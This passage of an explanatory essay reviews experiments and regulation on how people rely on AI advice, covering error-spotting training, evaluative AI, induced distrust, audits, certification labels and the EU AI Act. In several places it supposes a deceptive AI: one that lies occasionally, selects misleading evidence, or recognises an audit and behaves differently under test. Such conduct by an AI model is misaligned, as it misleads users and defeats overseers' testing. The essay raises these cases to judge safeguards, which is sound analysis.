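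A second experiment taught people about the AI's weaknesses instead of their own. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answers. Between two sets of ten reviews, three of the four groups practised finding the AI's errors on eight more. They corrected misleading highlights, marked the advice as right or wrong, and saw after each review what they had missed.

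The practice did not help people estimate the AI's accuracy. Both before and after it, participants thought the AI was right on fewer than six in ten reviews. In the groups that practised, correct answers fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. When people initially disagreed with the AI and either they or the AI was right, they rejected correct advice 70% of the time, up from 62%, and accepted wrong advice 39% of the time, up from 36%. So underreliance rose and overreliance did not fall. The decline in correct answers was most noticeable among people who saw the AI's errors first.

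The design may explain some of this. The researchers set the AI to be wrong on half the practice reviews, so people who trusted it less afterwards were responding to what they had seen. Tiredness may also have played a part, because the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which had no practice.

Training of this kind would do little to protect users from a deceptive system. Eight examples can reveal a mistake that a system makes often, but if the system lies in only 1% of cases, the eight examples would most likely include no lies. A maker who writes the tutorial for its own system could also choose examples that contain no lies.

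### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the recommendation itself is the problem. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, without ever giving an answer. Only three people in an audience of over a hundred told Miller they preferred Bluster. Most AI advisers are like Bluster, in that their explanations support whatever they have already recommended.

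In Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, the system narrows down the options and the user chooses which to examine. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the system highlights three of seven possible conditions. For one, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller draws on research into expert decisions, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

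Miller recommends this for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, but accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers. He also acknowledges that weighing evidence takes effort, and that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

Le and colleagues, including Miller, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports an option:

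weight of evidence = log(P(fact | option is true) ÷ P(fact | option is false))

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people with Eric's kind of chest pain have a strained muscle and 5% have heart trouble, so the odds of a strain are 19 to 1. His chest is tender to the touch, which is three times as common with a strain as with heart trouble. The pain also spreads to his arm, which is five times as common with heart trouble as with a strain. If the two facts are independent, the odds of a strain become 19 × 3 ÷ 5, or 11.4 to 1, and the chance of heart trouble is about 8%. Eric can see which fact supports each explanation and decide that an 8% chance of heart trouble is too high for him to stay at home.

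Le and colleagues tested the design by having 302 people judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
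| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Setting out the evidence on every option reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7, with no significant difference in the time people took. The trade-off was favourable partly because the AI was wrong about half the houses. The design would gain more correct answers than it lost only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time, even assuming that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then picked the right price.

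*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from offering users evidence on each side. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median, based on 20 personal facts, and could win up to £6 for accuracy. People who could click to see the evidence had the worst average error score (0.230, where always answering 50% would score 0.25), and people who saw only a recommendation had the best (0.173), but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only 63% of those who had to click for the evidence did so in every round. Kornowicz did not measure overreliance or underreliance.

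Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no difference in accuracy, this time with 290 people in Britain who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. They argue that accuracy can hide a change in how much evidence people require. Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones is right 80% of the time if half the themes are real. So is someone who accepts 90% and 30%, but the second person makes more false accusations if the "themes" are suspects. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as:

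c = −½ × (Z(share of real themes accepted) + Z(share of false themes accepted))

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a lower c means that people say yes on less evidence. The first person in the example has a c of 0 and the second about −0.38. In the experiment, AI recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, while evidence without a recommendation barely changed it. People without AI had a very cautious c of 1.16, so the recommendations made people less cautious but not credulous. People who had only the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation.

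All three tests used lay people, although Miller had expert decisions in mind. This is a common weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments in this field, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers.

People may use evidence more when they can read the original documents instead of the AI's account of them. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64% of participants opened both source documents for every claim, and only three of 208 never opened any. Participants followed correct advice 73% of the time and wrong advice 36%. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much having them helped.

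When a system is deceptive, it matters most who chooses the evidence. In Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence about one house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium, but the right answer was high. Nobody had planned this, but a deceiver could deliberately select evidence that misleads in the same way. If the app left out the pain in Eric's arm, the same calculation would put his chance of heart trouble at under 2%, even though everything on the screen would be true. The format helps more when someone other than the maker decides what it must include, such as the travel time of every route in Masters and colleagues' plain table.

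### Lowering trust on purpose

If people trust AI too much, designers could try to make them trust it less, which Pinhanez (2021) proposes as an ethical duty in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*. Pinhanez argues that AI systems imitate people's sense of which things are similar, which people can hardly explain themselves. An explanation therefore can't help ordinary users judge when to believe a result, but it can make them more confident in it.

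Pinhanez reports that Google, asked for the size of the world's economy, answered about $84.5 trillion in English but $226 trillion in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure was the world's total wealth, and introducing it as "a related answer" would have warned readers that it measured something else. IBM's Watson named Toronto as a US city while winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Most developers hide such errors, but Pinhanez thinks it was good for the public to see this one because it showed how unlike human thinking Watson's reasoning was.

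The proposal is less extreme than its title, because it rules out only explanations that raise users' confidence or trust and allows those that developers, auditors and regulators need. Its advice to express uncertainty has some experimental support. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong medical answers.

General distrust is harder to defend. Suppose a warning makes users reject ten more answers in every hundred, regardless of whether they are right. If the AI is right half the time, users avoid five errors and lose five right answers. If it is right 95% of the time, they avoid half an error on average and lose nine and a half right answers. The warning therefore does more harm as systems improve. The study that gave people practice in finding errors came close to testing this. They made more mistakes afterwards because they relied less on an AI that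 was better than they were. Pinhanez cites research showing that people who see a machine err prefer a human even when the machine performs better. Pinhanez treats this as a way to create distrust, but it is also evidence that distrust can lead people to choose the worse performer.

Avoiding every explanation that raises trust would also exclude some useful ones, such as those that told people which settings to change in Chakraborty and colleagues' egg-boiling task.

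The warning would protect people if it made them distrust a deceptive system, but the developer of such a system has no reason to display it, so it would appear mostly on honest products. Distrust also doesn't always change behaviour, and Lit and colleagues found that people followed advice they didn't trust.

### Tests, audits and labels

An outside auditor could run thousands of cases through the software in a day, which Eric can't do. The auditor could also submit pairs of patient cases that match except in one respect, and publish separate results for heart trouble and muscle strain. Patients could then see how accurate the software is on cases like theirs, without relying on a figure the seller chose.

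Testing works against a deceptive system only if the system behaves the same way under test as it does with customers. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests, and an AI system can do the same if it recognises an audit. Auditors can make this harder by posing as ordinary users or by sampling real conversations. They can also examine evidence other than the system's answers, such as contracts. If a chain of clinics pays for every patient a diagnosis app sends, the contract would reveal a motive for lying, while detecting the lies in the diagnoses might take thousands of test cases.

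Few users will read an audit, so certifiers turn the result into a label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels on AI in various scenarios. Labels increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system worked. But the survey did not test whether people trusted good systems more than bad ones, so it does not show whether the added trust was justified.

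Whether certification seals help users' trust follow the evidence depends on the certifier. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with the best-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier did little checking, and dubious sites had more to gain from a seal.

Suppose, for example, that half of all diagnostic apps are good, and that 20% of the good apps and 60% of the bad ones apply for a label.

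| Certifier | Good applicants that pass | Bad applicants that pass | Chance that a labelled app is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Lax | 95% | 80% | 28% |

The strict certifier's label raises the chance that an app is good from 50% to 75%, but if Eric relied on the lax certifier's label, he would do worse than if he chose an app at random. He can't tell the two certifiers apart from the label, and if the companies they certify pay them, both have a reason to be lenient. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases.

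### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to provide some of this evidence. Their instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. These requirements address several ways a true accuracy figure can mislead.

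However, the instructions are for organisations and professionals who use the system, and the Act excludes people who use an app for personal purposes. A clinic that bought HealthChecker would be entitled to its instructions under this rule, but Eric would not.

The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which could include HealthChecker.

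A separate duty, which still applies from 2 August 2026 despite the delay, requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Such labels eventually helped people in Jiang and colleagues' game, probably because they could also see how each bot behaved. People can't learn from the label alone how good an AI is. Eric would learn nothing from it, since he already knows that HealthChecker is software.

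Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover an app that persuaded heart patients to stay at home, but it might not cover one that sent healthy people to a clinic for profit if they lost only some time and a fee.

In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive business practices, which it used against Workado's accuracy claim. In December 2024 it applied the same law to a fairness claim, accusing IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. But this law does not generally require a seller who makes no claim to publish an accuracy figure. The FTC also usually acts after customers have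 relied on the claim, and only if someone has found out that it was false.
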